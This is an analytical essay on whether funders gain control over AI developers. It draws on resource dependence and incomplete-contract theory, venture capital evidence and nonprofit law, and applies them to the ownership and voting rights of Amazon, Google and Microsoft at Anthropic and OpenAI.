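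A funder may also influence a developer without demanding anything. *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review by Nienhüser, describes how an organisation's environment affects the distribution of power inside it, which affects the choice and removal of executives and, in turn, what the organisation does. If a developer badly needs chips, for example, the managers who are good at getting them may gain influence and eventually run the company. They might then make decisions that suit the chip suppliers, even though no supplier asked for their promotion. This kind of influence would be very hard to prove.

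In 2005, Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski argued that researchers should separate two aspects of dependence that the 1978 theory had combined. Power imbalance is the difference between how much each side depends on the other, and mutual dependence is the sum of the two dependences. Emerson had defined similar quantities, which he called power advantage and cohesion, but he defined cohesion as the average of the two dependences.

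General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body are a well-known case of high mutual dependence. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) recounts that General Motors could not easily buy car bodies in large numbers from anyone but Fisher, and Fisher sold most of its bodies to General Motors. Each could have seriously damaged the other, so neither had an obvious advantage, but both had a strong reason to reach an agreement.

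In manufacturers' relationships with their suppliers, Gulati and Sytch (2007) measured separately how much the two sides depended on each other and which side depended more. Manufacturers performed better when both sides depended heavily on each other, partly because they worked together more closely and exchanged better information. Manufacturers performed worse when they had the advantage over the supplier, and an advantage for the supplier had no effect on their performance. The study did not measure who made the decisions, but it gives reason to doubt that firms gain much by exploiting a partner that needs them.

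### A bargaining example

Economists describe dependence in terms of each party's outside option, which is what it would have if the relationship ended. In the bargaining theory that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, two parties divide what they produce together so that their gains over their outside options, multiplied together, are as large as possible.

Suppose a cloud provider and a developer can produce 100 together, and the provider supplies 80% of the inputs. Without the developer, the provider could rent its servers to others and make 50. Without the provider, the developer could make only 10. If the provider receives x, the developer receives 100 − x, and they choose the x that maximises

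(x − 50) × (100 − x − 10)

The provider gets 70 and the developer 30, so each gains 20 over its outside option. If a rival provider then offers the developer servers on terms that would let it make 45, the developer stays with the original provider, which still supplies 80% of the inputs, but the split changes to 52.5 for the provider and 47.5 for the developer.

In general, the provider receives 50 plus half the difference between the two outside options. The formula doesn't include the inputs. If the parties divided the 100 in proportion to what they put in, the provider would get 80 in both cases.

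The next table adds two cases in which the outside options are equal.

| Situation | Provider's outside option | Developer's outside option | Provider gets | Developer gets | Joint loss if they part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one suitable provider | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| A rival provider appears | 50 | 45 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 5 |
| Both have poor alternatives | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Both have good alternatives | 45 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

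The bottom two rows have no power imbalance and the same split. But mutual dependence is much higher when both parties have poor alternatives, because they would lose 80 by parting instead of 10. The example shows why Casciaro and Piskorski wanted two measures, because the imbalance determines who gets more and mutual dependence determines how much the parties would lose by parting.

Money that the provider has already spent doesn't increase its share. Suppose it gave the developer 30 last year and cannot get it back. The provider then ends up with x − 30 if the two sides agree and 50 − 30 if they part. Its gain from agreeing is still x − 50, so the split remains 70 to 30.

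The earlier payment may even have weakened the provider. If the developer spent the money on its own chips and could now make 20 alone, the provider's part falls to 65. It also falls to 65 if the provider took shares in return for the money and those shares would lose 10 in value if the relationship ended, because the provider's outside option is then 40.

A funder can still have leverage through money it has promised but not yet paid, which it may be able to withhold, and through money the developer will want in future. Its leverage is greatest just before it pays, when it can ask for rights that will last after the money is spent.

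One weakness of the example is that it treats the end of the relationship as the fallback whenever the parties disagree. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued that an outside option matters only if it is better than what a party would get by staying and bargaining. If both would get 50 by staying, a developer that could make 45 elsewhere gains nothing by mentioning it. The outcome then depends on how well each side can hold out during the dispute. A large cloud company can probably wait for months, while a developer without servers would lose customers within hours.

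The other weakness matters more for AI developers. The example is about dividing money, and a say in decisions is only one of the things a provider could ask for. A provider might instead use its advantage to charge higher prices and leave every decision to the developer. Dependence may make it possible for a provider to influence decisions, but whether it does so depends on what it wants.

### Tests in organisations

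Universities were an early place to test the theory because their departments compete for one budget. In two papers published in 1974, Pfeffer and Salancik studied the departments of a single university. Departments that brought in more outside grants and contracts had more power, as the theory predicts, since the whole university relied on that money. More powerful departments also got a larger share of the budget, even after the researchers accounted for teaching load, national rank and number of staff.

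Causation could also run the other way, since a department that already has power can hire more researchers, who then win more grants. In *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, Hills and Mahoney (1978) examined university budgets over several years and found that bargaining between coalitions was easiest to see when money was relatively scarce. A funder's influence might likewise be hard to see when a developer has plenty of cash and reappear when cash runs short.

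Pfeffer and Salancik's book contains two tests that involve separate organisations, both with governments as customers. In one, managers of Israeli firms said how much profit they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. Managers whose firms made a larger share of their sales to the government said they would give up more, but the question was hypothetical and they had no money at stake.

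The other test, which Salancik also published separately in 1979, is closer to a study of behaviour. American defence contractors had to comply with affirmative action laws on employing women. Salancik looked at how they replied to women who asked about jobs, and found a strong correlation between encouraging replies and how much a contractor depended on the government. This is good evidence that a customer can affect something unrelated to what it buys. But an encouraging letter is easy to send and doesn't mean the woman would be hired. The law also put pressure on the contractors, so the study can't show how much a customer would achieve through its purchases alone.

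Law firms are a better comparison for private funders, who can't pass laws. Christine Beckman and Damon Phillips studied elite American firms and their publicly traded clients. Firms promoted more women to partner when their clients had women as chief lawyer, chief executive or board director. The effect was stronger in firms with few clients, which would find it harder to replace one. A dependence theory implies this difference, which the size of a client's payments alone would not explain. The clients may not have asked for anything, since a firm might promote women because it expects such clients to approve.

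The broadest evidence comes from a 2013 meta-analysis by Johannes Drees and Pursey Heugens, which combined the results of earlier studies of alliances, joint ventures, mergers, shared directors and bringing outside work in-house. Organisations that depended more on others were more likely to make such arrangements, and the arrangements gave them more autonomy and legitimacy. This supports the theory's account of how organisations respond to dependence. It is weaker evidence on whether the stronger party gets its way in particular decisions, because few of these arrangements reveal who prevailed.

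Another weakness of the older studies of mergers and shared directors is that they compared whole industries. As Davis and Cobb point out, a pattern among industries need not hold for the firms in them. For example, the 1978 book reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries. But US law has banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914, and the apparent overlaps probably came from industry categories so broad that drug companies counted as competitors of paint makers.

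The tests on law firms and defence contractors come closest to the question about AI developers, and both found an effect. In both cases, though, the weaker organisation could meet the demand with little sacrifice. None of the tests involved a funder asking an organisation to give up something central to it, such as its choice of leader.

### Dependence in the AI industry

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of large technology companies, applied the argument to AI developers in 2025. It traced the developers' partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to their growing need for compute. Unlike smaller cloud firms, these three companies also have data, skilled staff and established ways to reach customers. One smaller firm, CoreWeave, relied almost entirely on big technology companies for its business.

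A developer could try to escape its dependence on cloud companies by using less compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's latest model at a fraction of the computing cost. The AI Now Institute doubted that such savings would end developers' dependence, because the most advanced models would still need a great deal of compute and cheaper AI would attract more users. Cloud companies would profit from high prices if compute stayed scarce, and from lower costs if it did not.

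This argument gives strong reason to think developers will keep needing cloud companies, but weaker reason to think any one cloud company can direct them. A developer may need the industry and still be able to replace any firm in it, like the home builder in a town with twenty banks. The AI Now Institute itself described these partnerships as moving from exclusivity towards mutual dependence. OpenAI's board could use a contract clause to deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most advanced technology, and OpenAI officials had reportedly proposed doing so. Pfeffer and Salancik's fifth condition fails in this case because the developer controls something its funder needs.

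The objection is weaker if chips are so scarce that rival cloud companies have no capacity to spare, because a full supplier is not a real alternative. Developers now have more suppliers to choose from, which reduces their dependence under Emerson's formula, but their needs have also grown, which increases it.

Developers have better alternatives to investors' money than they had in 2025, when the AI Now Institute saw no clear path to profit for the industry and thought OpenAI was unlikely to earn much from ChatGPT's users. Anthropic's revenue now comes close to covering its costs. Customers can therefore replace investors to some extent, but developers still have to spend that revenue on another company's chips.

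*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, looked at dependence from inside the companies. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments. In their account, a buyer offers a high price for a company and plans to run it more profitably but less responsibly. Each small shareholder knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors who want to keep control adopt the profitable policies before a buyer appears.

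OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power over their boards. The chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and technology suppliers, who had received large stakes in the companies' future profits and also provided scarce labour and compute. Their stakes gave them a reason to push for profit, and the companies' need for their labour and compute gave them the power to do so. An ordinary investor has the same motive but would be easier to replace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2023 that the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

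The chapter suggests that developers could raise money through special bonds, such as debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's mission, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers instead of giving them shares. A cloud company paid only in cash would have less motive to favor risky, profitable decisions, but it would keep its means of influencing them, because the developer would depend on its servers as much as before. According to the chapter, such bonds would probably attract too few investors.

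The chapter's main weakness is that it has little evidence that superstakeholders caused the drift. It relies largely on the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and soon reinstated him, and it concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the board. Employees and Microsoft wanted the same outcome, so the episode cannot show what either would have achieved alone. A move towards profit also does not show that anyone forced it. OpenAI's founders had decided years earlier that they could not compete without far more capital, and they might have made the same commercial decisions with suppliers who held no shares.

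The chapter also assumed that both companies would remain private, with few outside shareholders. Anthropic has since gone public, so the pressure that Hart and Zingales described may now apply to it, although its voting structure makes a hostile takeover harder.

Both arguments also assume that a supplier can stop supplying. A cloud company that has signed a contract to provide servers for ten years cannot lawfully withdraw them just because it dislikes a developer's choice of chief executive. It may control the servers physically, but until the contract ends it has given up much of the discretion over them that gives it power. The contract may require the developer to keep paying, even if a cheaper supplier appears.

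## The view that power follows written rights

Lawyers and economists usually start with what the parties agreed in writing, because a signed contract can limit even a supplier that a developer badly needs. In their view, if two funders each pay $5 billion but only one buys voting rights, that funder has much more say.

### Why votes usually come with shares

Most companies give one vote to each share and none to lenders, employees or customers. The American law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote the best-known defence of this arrangement in the 1980s and in a 1991 book. They described shareholders as residual claimants, who receive whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else.

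Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes its lenders $70 million. If a decision adds or loses $10 million, the shareholders take the whole gain or loss, and the lenders get $70 million either way. Employees and suppliers also have fixed wages and prices, so the shareholders have the best reason to weigh each decision carefully. Hayden and Bodie summarise the argument as having two premises, that shareholders are the most economically vulnerable people in the company and that they all want it to be worth as much as possible.

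Similar reasoning favours giving every share the same vote. A founder who controls a company but owns only 11% of it bears $11 million of the loss when a decision costs the company $100 million, so he would gain from approving it if it brought him $20 million personally. If he needed half the shares to win the vote, he would bear $50 million of the loss and refuse. The practical evidence is mixed, though. *Is "One Share–One Vote" the Best System?*, strategy+business' summary of a 2007 paper by Mike Burkart and Samuel Lee, notes that equal votes make it easier for a buyer to take over a company and improve it, but that Google and Berkshire Hathaway have succeeded without them.

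The main objection is that people other than shareholders also bear losses. An employee may have spent ten years learning skills that no other firm wants, and a supplier may have built a plant for a single customer. If the company in the example fell in value to $60 million, the shareholders would have nothing left to lose and the lenders would bear every further loss. Easterbrook and Fischel replied that these groups had agreed in their contracts to leave the remaining profits and the votes to shareholders. But a wage contract rarely compensates someone for skills that become worthless when the company closes.

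The second premise is also doubtful when a shareholder sells things to the company. Suppose a cloud provider owns 20% of a developer, and the developer is choosing between the provider's servers and a rival's that would cost $100 million less. If the developer picks the more expensive servers, the provider loses $20 million as a shareholder but may gain far more as the seller. The developer's other owners therefore have a good reason to withhold votes from the provider.

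### What contracts leave open

Votes matter mostly because they choose the directors, who deal with whatever nobody settled in advance. Nearly all long contracts are what economists call incomplete, meaning they do not cover every situation that might arise. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives the example of a computer maker such as IBM signing a contract with a software producer such as Microsoft in 1980, when neither side could have written a sensible clause about the rise of the internet.

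Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover every other decision. They defined ownership as holding the residual control rights. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book, which then sells better than expected. If the contract doesn't provide for a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

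The shareholders of a company hold its residual control rights as a group and delegate them to the board. A funder with specific rights can therefore insist on those, and the board decides everything else. For example, if a cloud contract covers chatbots but not AI agents, which nobody thought of when signing it, the developer decides what to do with its agents because it owns the model.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined ownership more narrowly, as only the power to exclude others from the asset. This power is enough to give the owner influence over people. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer who dislikes that worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A funder with a contract but no votes is in the customer's position, since it can stop dealing with the developer but cannot replace its chief executive.

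They illustrated this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only one guest, a tycoon, would pay for, and the tycoon values the meals at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later has to split the 240 equally with the skipper and the tycoon. He would get 80, which is less than the training costs, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can do without this skipper, so he splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120. That makes the training worthwhile, so the chef serves the tycoon better when the tycoon controls access to the galley.

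The staff of an AI developer likewise have reason to please whoever can shut them out of the models and the compute. That is normally the developer's management, even if a funder paid for the chips. A cloud company that owns the data centre could in principle exclude everyone, but it has usually agreed not to for the length of the contract.

### When an investor needs control

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton asked in 1992 who should have control when a founder has an idea but no money. Their paper, *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, starts from a conflict of interest. The investor cares only about money, while the founder also cares about private benefits he can't transfer to anyone else, such as a better reputation or the satisfaction of running the project.

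This example simplifies one from Vauhkonen's *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (2003). Good and bad years are equally likely. Once the founder and investor know which kind of year it is, whoever has control either carries on with the founder's plan or sells the company. The investor gets all the cash under the contract, and the private benefits are measured in the same units as the cash.

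| | Carry on: cash | Carry on: founder's benefit | Sell: cash | Sell: founder's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 100 | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| Bad year | 0 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

The two of them get the highest total by carrying on in a good year (250, versus 200 from selling) and selling in a bad year (60, versus 30 from carrying on).

First, suppose the founder always has control. In a good year he carries on, and the investor gets 100. In a bad year he would also rather carry on, but he can offer to sell if she lets him keep the 60 from the sale. She would get nothing if he carried on, so she has no reason to refuse. The model assumes that the founder makes the offers and the investor can only accept or reject them. She therefore gets 100 half the time, or 50 on average, and won't fund a project that costs more than that. The contract could instead promise the founder half the sale price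 in a bad year. He would then be willing to sell without renegotiating, and she would get 65 on average.

Now suppose the project costs 75. The founder can't always keep control, because the investor would expect to lose money. But if the investor takes control only in bad years, she sells and collects 60 in those years. With the 100 she collects in good years, she averages 80, more than the project's cost. The founder still runs the company when it is doing well, and the two sides make the best choice every time.

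If the project costs 120, the investor needs control in good years as well. She then sells for 200, although carrying on is worth 250 to her and the founder together. The founder would like to pay her to carry on, but she would want at least 100 and he has no money.

| Who has control | Investor's average cash | Average value to both together |
|---|---|---|
| Founder always | 50, or 65 with the bonus | 155 |
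| Founder in good years, investor in bad years | 80 | 155 |
| Investor always | 130 | 130 |

Vauhkonen's version has a third, intermediate kind of year in which the founder and investor share control, but the pattern is similar. The founder can keep control if the project costs up to 33.3. Control has to depend on results if it costs between 33.3 and 73.3, and the investor needs full control when the cost is close to 116.7.

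He also pointed out that Aghion and Bolton had been too pessimistic about investor control. Suppose the investor always has control but the contract promises the founder half the cash in good years. Selling would bring her 100. The founder can offer to give up his half if she carries on, which also brings her 100, so she has no reason to refuse. The founder gets the decision he wants without the right to make it, because he can trade his cash-flow right for it.

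In this model, a larger contribution brings an investor more control when the parties sign the contract, but after that the amount she has paid makes no difference to what she can decide. She asks for control because she could not otherwise expect to get her money back. An investor who is sure of repayment needs no control, as Hart notes about safe loans.

Private benefits are the least convincing part of Aghion and Bolton's model. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, called the notion somewhat vague. He recalled that he and Aghion had first assumed that founders were more optimistic than investors, but dropped this on the advice of colleagues. The original assumption may suit AI developers better, because people who argue over whether to release an AI model often disagree about how dangerous it is.

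### Having a right and knowing enough to use it

Aghion and Bolton assumed that whoever has control knows which choice is best for them. Aghion and Tirole dropped that assumption, so in their model a board overrules its managers only when it is well informed and disagrees with them.

A board could try to solve this by watching more closely, but the manager would then have less reason to look for projects. In the model, he gains (1 − E)·b from finding a project he likes, where b is its value to him and E is again the chance that the board is informed. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, his gain falls by half, from 0.8·b to 0.4·b. If the manager has formal authority instead, his gain is (1 − E·β)·b, where β is the fraction of b that he would get from the board's favourite project. If β is 0.5, the same rise in E lowers his gain only from 0.9·b to 0.7·b.

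A funder may do better by leaving decisions to the developer, particularly if it is paying for the staff's ideas. Close supervision can also make the funder less informed. Aghion and Tirole found that when a superior and a subordinate want very different things, the subordinate may withhold information for fear that the superior will use it to overrule him.

In Dessein's model in *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances*, founders offer control rights to show that they share the investor's goals. The less the investor knows, the more formal control she gets and the less she interferes. An investor with many control rights may therefore seldom use them.

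### What venture capitalists get

The best evidence on how investors and founders divide these rights comes from the contracts of venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) collected the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 American companies between 1986 and 1999. The median round was $4.5 million. Other funds usually invested alongside these firms, and the researchers added together the stakes of all the venture capitalists in each company. The table gives average shares for a company that meets all its targets, and how often each side has a majority.

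| | Venture capitalists | Founders | Others, or neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cash-flow rights | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| Share of votes | 54% | 34% | 13% |
| Share of board seats | 41% | 35% | 23% |
| Has a majority of votes | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Has a majority of the board | 25% | 14% | 61% |

Venture capitalists had a majority of the votes about twice as often as they had a majority of the board. The difference usually comes from a separate agreement on who picks the directors. In most companies neither the investors nor the founders had a board majority, and the deciding seats went to outsiders whom both had approved. An investor with half of a company's value, or even half of its votes, may or may not be able to dismiss the chief executive.

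Many of the contracts also shifted control to investors when results were poor, much as in Aghion and Bolton's model. Venture capitalists had a voting majority in 69% of cases if the company missed its targets, compared with 53% if it met them. In one contract, they gained voting control if earnings fell below an agreed amount. Investors usually gave up their special rights when a company did very well. In 95% of the rounds, their shares would convert to ordinary shares if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price they had paid.

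Venture capitalists seem to gain power as they put in more money, which fits the model less well and is closer to what resource theory would suggest. In the study's published figures, they had a majority of the votes in 41% of first rounds and 53% of all rounds, and a majority of the board in 12% of first rounds and 25% of all rounds. Hart, working from an earlier version of the study, had reported that they had less control in late rounds, and he argued that a company close to success has less need to give control away.

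The average shares also look fairly proportional, since venture capitalists had about half of the cash-flow rights and slightly more than half of the votes. But the contracts varied a lot and took much effort to write, which counts against a simple link between money and power. Nearly three-quarters made some right depend on later events. Investors would have little reason to negotiate such terms if supplying the money were enough to give them a say.

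But the study recorded which rights investors had, not what happened when they disagreed with a founder. The venture capitalists were also a select group of firms the researchers already knew, and they invested only for financial return. A cloud company that invests in a developer also has other goals, so it may accept very different terms.

### Why a funder might accept no votes

Some models suggest that an investor should never accept shares without votes. In Yerramilli (2011), leaving the manager in control, as non-voting shares do, is never the best arrangement because he could refuse to close a failing company until the investor paid him. Funders do buy such shares, however, for several possible reasons.

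Funders compete for deals. Goldstein explains in *Financial Contracting* that Aghion and Bolton gave the founder all the bargaining power in their model because many investors were available. A funder that insists on more control than it needs then loses the deal to one that does not. A founder with a promising company and several offers can keep all the votes, while one with a single offer may have to accept whatever terms the investor wants.

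Founders who care strongly about control also have reason to pay for it. Aghion and Tirole argue that people are more willing to take part when they have authority over the decisions that matter most to them. If the founders would accept a lower price for their shares to keep the votes, a funder that cares little about voting gets a good deal.

Commercial returns are probably more important for cloud companies and chipmakers. Hart and Moore observed that a firm can acquire part of another firm's profits by contract and needs ownership only if it wants control. A funder that earns money from renting servers or reselling the developer's models needs to recover less from its shares. In the example where the project costs 120, an ordinary investor needs control in every year. A cloud company that expects to make 45 on server rentals needs only 75 from the project, so it can let the founder keep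 control in good years. If it expects to make 70, it needs only 50, and the founder can keep control in every year.

Merger law gives large companies another reason to accept shares without votes. In the United States, a company that wants to buy more than a certain value of another company's voting shares usually has to notify the government and wait before buying them. Non-voting shares generally fall outside this rule, although regulators can still challenge the deal. Board seats are riskier for a funder that builds its own AI models, because US law bans competitors from sharing directors. A funder in this position may have wanted votes but decided they were not worth the trouble.

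A funder's shares look the same whether it gave up votes because it didn't care about the decisions or because it wanted to avoid regulators. A funder that didn't care will probably leave the decisions to the developer, but one that was avoiding regulators may still care a great deal and may look for influence by other means, such as its supply contracts.

Votes may also be worth little to a small shareholder. A funder with 10% of the votes in a company whose founders have 60% would lose every vote in which the founders opposed it. It might sensibly exchange those votes for one specific right, such as a veto over selling the company to its main rival.

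### Gifts to organisations without owners

Donors have a weaker legal position than shareholders. According to Page and Katz (2012), non-profits have no owners in the conventional sense, and the people who control them may earn no more than reasonable pay. Non-profits have no shares, so giving them money does not bring votes. Usually, either the board chooses its own successors or the members elect it.

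The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained in 1980 why anyone would give money on these terms. His theory, which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* calls the leading economic explanation, is contract failure. Someone who pays a charity to send food abroad can't easily check whether the food arrives. A business owner could send less and keep the difference. A non-profit may not distribute its profits to the people who run it, so they have less reason to cheat. On this account, donors rely on this restriction and don't expect to supervise the managers themselves.

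A gift therefore gives the donor no control unless its terms grant some. The donor can restrict the money to a purpose, pay in instalments that depend on results, or ask for a board seat as a condition. Suppose someone gives a research charity $10 million for work on AI safety. The charity may not spend it on a new office, but it can still dismiss its chief executive or spend its other money as it likes. Donors have trouble enforcing even written restrictions, because in American states the attorney general usually enforces them. *Constraining Managers Without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2005) treats state law as the main check on non-profit managers and compares how strict each state's rules were.

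A donor can still have informal influence. A charity that gets half its income from one person has good reason to listen to them, as resource dependence theory predicts. But the donor can't make the board obey, and the influence ends when the charity no longer needs the money.

A non-profit that owns a business has investors as well as donors. Eldar and Orberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, argue that the law puts too much weight on whether such a non-profit is independent of its donors or founders. They think it should give priority to independence from the business's investors, who stand to profit if the non-profit neglects its purpose. A donor who wants the non-profit to pursue its mission has no such conflict unless they are also an investor.

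### Renegotiating under pressure

The most serious objection to this view is that the parties can rewrite their contracts. Just before making a payment, a funder with no votes can use its leverage to ask for a new board or a different share structure. The original rights then seem to matter only while no powerful party wants to change them.

Grossman and Hart assumed that once the two sides know what has happened, they can always renegotiate and reach the decision that is best for them jointly. Ownership still matters because it determines what each side gets. Suppose a second print run would bring in 60 more than it costs, so the books get printed whoever owns the press. If the printer owns the press, the publisher needs the printer's consent, and they might each get 30. If the publisher owns the press and can easily hire someone else to run it, the publisher keeps nearly all of the 60.

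A funder that wants a right it doesn't have must offer something for it, and the developer's need for money affects how much. A developer with a year's cash can ask a high price or refuse. One that must pay its staff next week may grant the right in return for a payment it would otherwise have received with no conditions.

The objection is strongest when only one side has money. In Hart's example, a founder has 10% of a project and gets $100 of private benefit from continuing it. If he has control and continuing would lose $200, he bears $20 of the loss and would want at least $80 to close the project. The investor would save $180, so she can easily afford to pay him. If the investor has control and the loss is only $80, continuing is worth $92 to the founder after his share of the loss. The investor would accept $72 to let the project continue, but he has no money to pay her. Over several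 rounds of funding, control could shift towards whoever has cash, even if every change is voluntary.

A developer can protect itself by saving cash, as Bolton noted about founders whose investors have control. It can also give the important rights to people who don't benefit from selling them, such as trustees without shares. A funder can't simply pay such a trustee to agree to a change, but it could still threaten to withdraw funding that the company needs, and a trustee who cares about the company's survival might then agree.

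A renegotiation usually leaves evidence, whoever wins, because the parties have to amend a contract or charter to make the change last. Researchers can compare the old and new terms and check what the funder gave in return. If funders often get new rights just before a payment, their money has probably brought them more say than the first contract gave them. A developer's written rights remain effective if it keeps refusing to grant new ones even when it urgently needs funding.

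## What votes the largest investors in AI developers hold

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, together own 28.4% of the company but have no vote on ordinary matters. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose who owned it and who could vote, in more detail than private companies usually do. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

The table compares ownership with votes at five AI developers. The Anthropic figures come from its November 2026 filings. The OpenAI stakes date from its October 2025 reorganisation, and the Meta figures are from 2025. The SpaceX figures predate its 2026 stock-market listing and its merger that year with xAI, which makes the Grok models.

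| Developer | Holder | Share of the company | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.7% | None on general matters |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.7% | None on general matters |
| Anthropic | Seven founders | About 13% | About 61% of general votes |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | Does not appoint directors |
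| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints the board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 61% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | About 42% | About 79% |
| Google DeepMind | Google | All | All |

General votes cover whatever a company puts to its shareholders as a group, including the election of any directors whom no one has a special right to choose. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has about 240 million shares after the offering, counting options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's shares carry 1.6% of the votes, for a total of 11.2%, and a special share that the founders hold jointly carries another 50.1%.

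### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which, unlike the public's Class A shares, carry no vote unless the law requires one. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally requires one for a charter change that would harm the class. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's part of the Class N shares at 33.9%. Amazon's stake in the company was then 14.7%, which implies that the whole class makes up about 43% of the company. Anthropic later sold more shares than it had planned, and Amazon's stake fell to 14.6%, as Bercea noted from the final prospectus in *Anthropic IPO*.

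The size of these stakes depends heavily on when each funder invested. Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024 through notes. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), the two cloud companies' notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the investment. At $2.09, $4 billion becomes 1.9 billion shares. Nvidia spent about $10 billion in November 2026 and got about 120 million shares at $83 each, so it paid two and a half times that $4 billion for about a sixteenth as many shares. The difference is not surprising, since early investors took more risk, but it makes ownership a poor measure of how much a funder contributed.

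If Class N shares could vote, Amazon's 14.7% stake would give it about 7.3% of the general votes, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% and all the other voting shares divide the remaining 49.9%.

The investment firm ICONIQ Capital does not also supply Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported that its stake was worth about $17 billion, roughly a tenth of what Amazon's was worth at the offering price. Anthropic created Class N mainly for business partners, so ICONIQ presumably holds voting shares. If it does, it has more votes than the largest funder, which would fit the argument for withholding votes from shareholders who also supply the company.

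When a partner sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, the share generally converts into a Class A share, which carries a vote. Amazon can therefore transfer voting power to a buyer, although it cannot vote the shares itself.

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering, at $83 each, the same price the public paid for shares with votes. They seem to have valued a vote at close to nothing, perhaps because the founders hold so many votes that no other shareholder can change the result of a general vote. They may also have wanted to avoid US merger rules, which apply mainly to voting shares.

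Amazon also passed up a larger stake. Converting all of its notes would have given it 23.8% of Anthropic, above an ownership cap that Amazon "has elected not to waive", according to the filing. Infobae gives the cap as 12%, so Anthropic must calculate it differently from the 14.7%. Google has a cap of 14.99% and has not reached it. Amazon still gains if the share price rises, because its notes become more valuable, and as a lender it would come before shareholders if Anthropic failed. A funder seeking control of Anthropic through ownership would be unlikely to make this choice, but Amazon gave up very little because the extra shares would have had no votes either.

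### The founders' special share

Anthropic's founders did not have this control when they began preparing to go public. The first confidential draft of the prospectus had no special share for them, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a corporate lawyer who compared the seven drafts. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the company wanted to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Each of the seven founders has about 3.2% of the Class A shares, and the special share raises their combined general votes from about 22% to about 61%.

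The founders own the share, called Class F, through a company named Founder LLC. Its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The share has no claim on the company's value. Its 50.1% of the vote stays fixed however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, so future investors cannot dilute it.

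If the founders cannot reach a decision, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as everyone else's. Suppose one founder has left and the remaining six split three to three over a merger. If the other shareholders favour the merger by 60 to 40, the Class F votes also go 60 to 40, and the merger passes. Public investors can therefore decide a general vote, but only when the founders are deadlocked.

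Anthropic says it chose the arrangement because the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Under Nasdaq's rules Anthropic is a "controlled company", which exempts it from some requirements on independent directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

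Anthropic's founders got new rights when the company was about to sell $81 billion of shares, which fits poorly with the idea that funders gain rights by renegotiating just before they pay. Investors do not seem to have demanded much of a discount in return. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and the first trade was at $111.50. The company already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have postponed the sale if investors had objected. A developer short of cash might not have been able to insist on the same terms.

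### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The trust holds one Class T share. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, although it had three in August 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. The trustees vote the share as a unit, earn nothing from it and cannot sell it, so an investor cannot buy it from them.

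The trustees do not run the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they elect and remove directors, who can then change the management.

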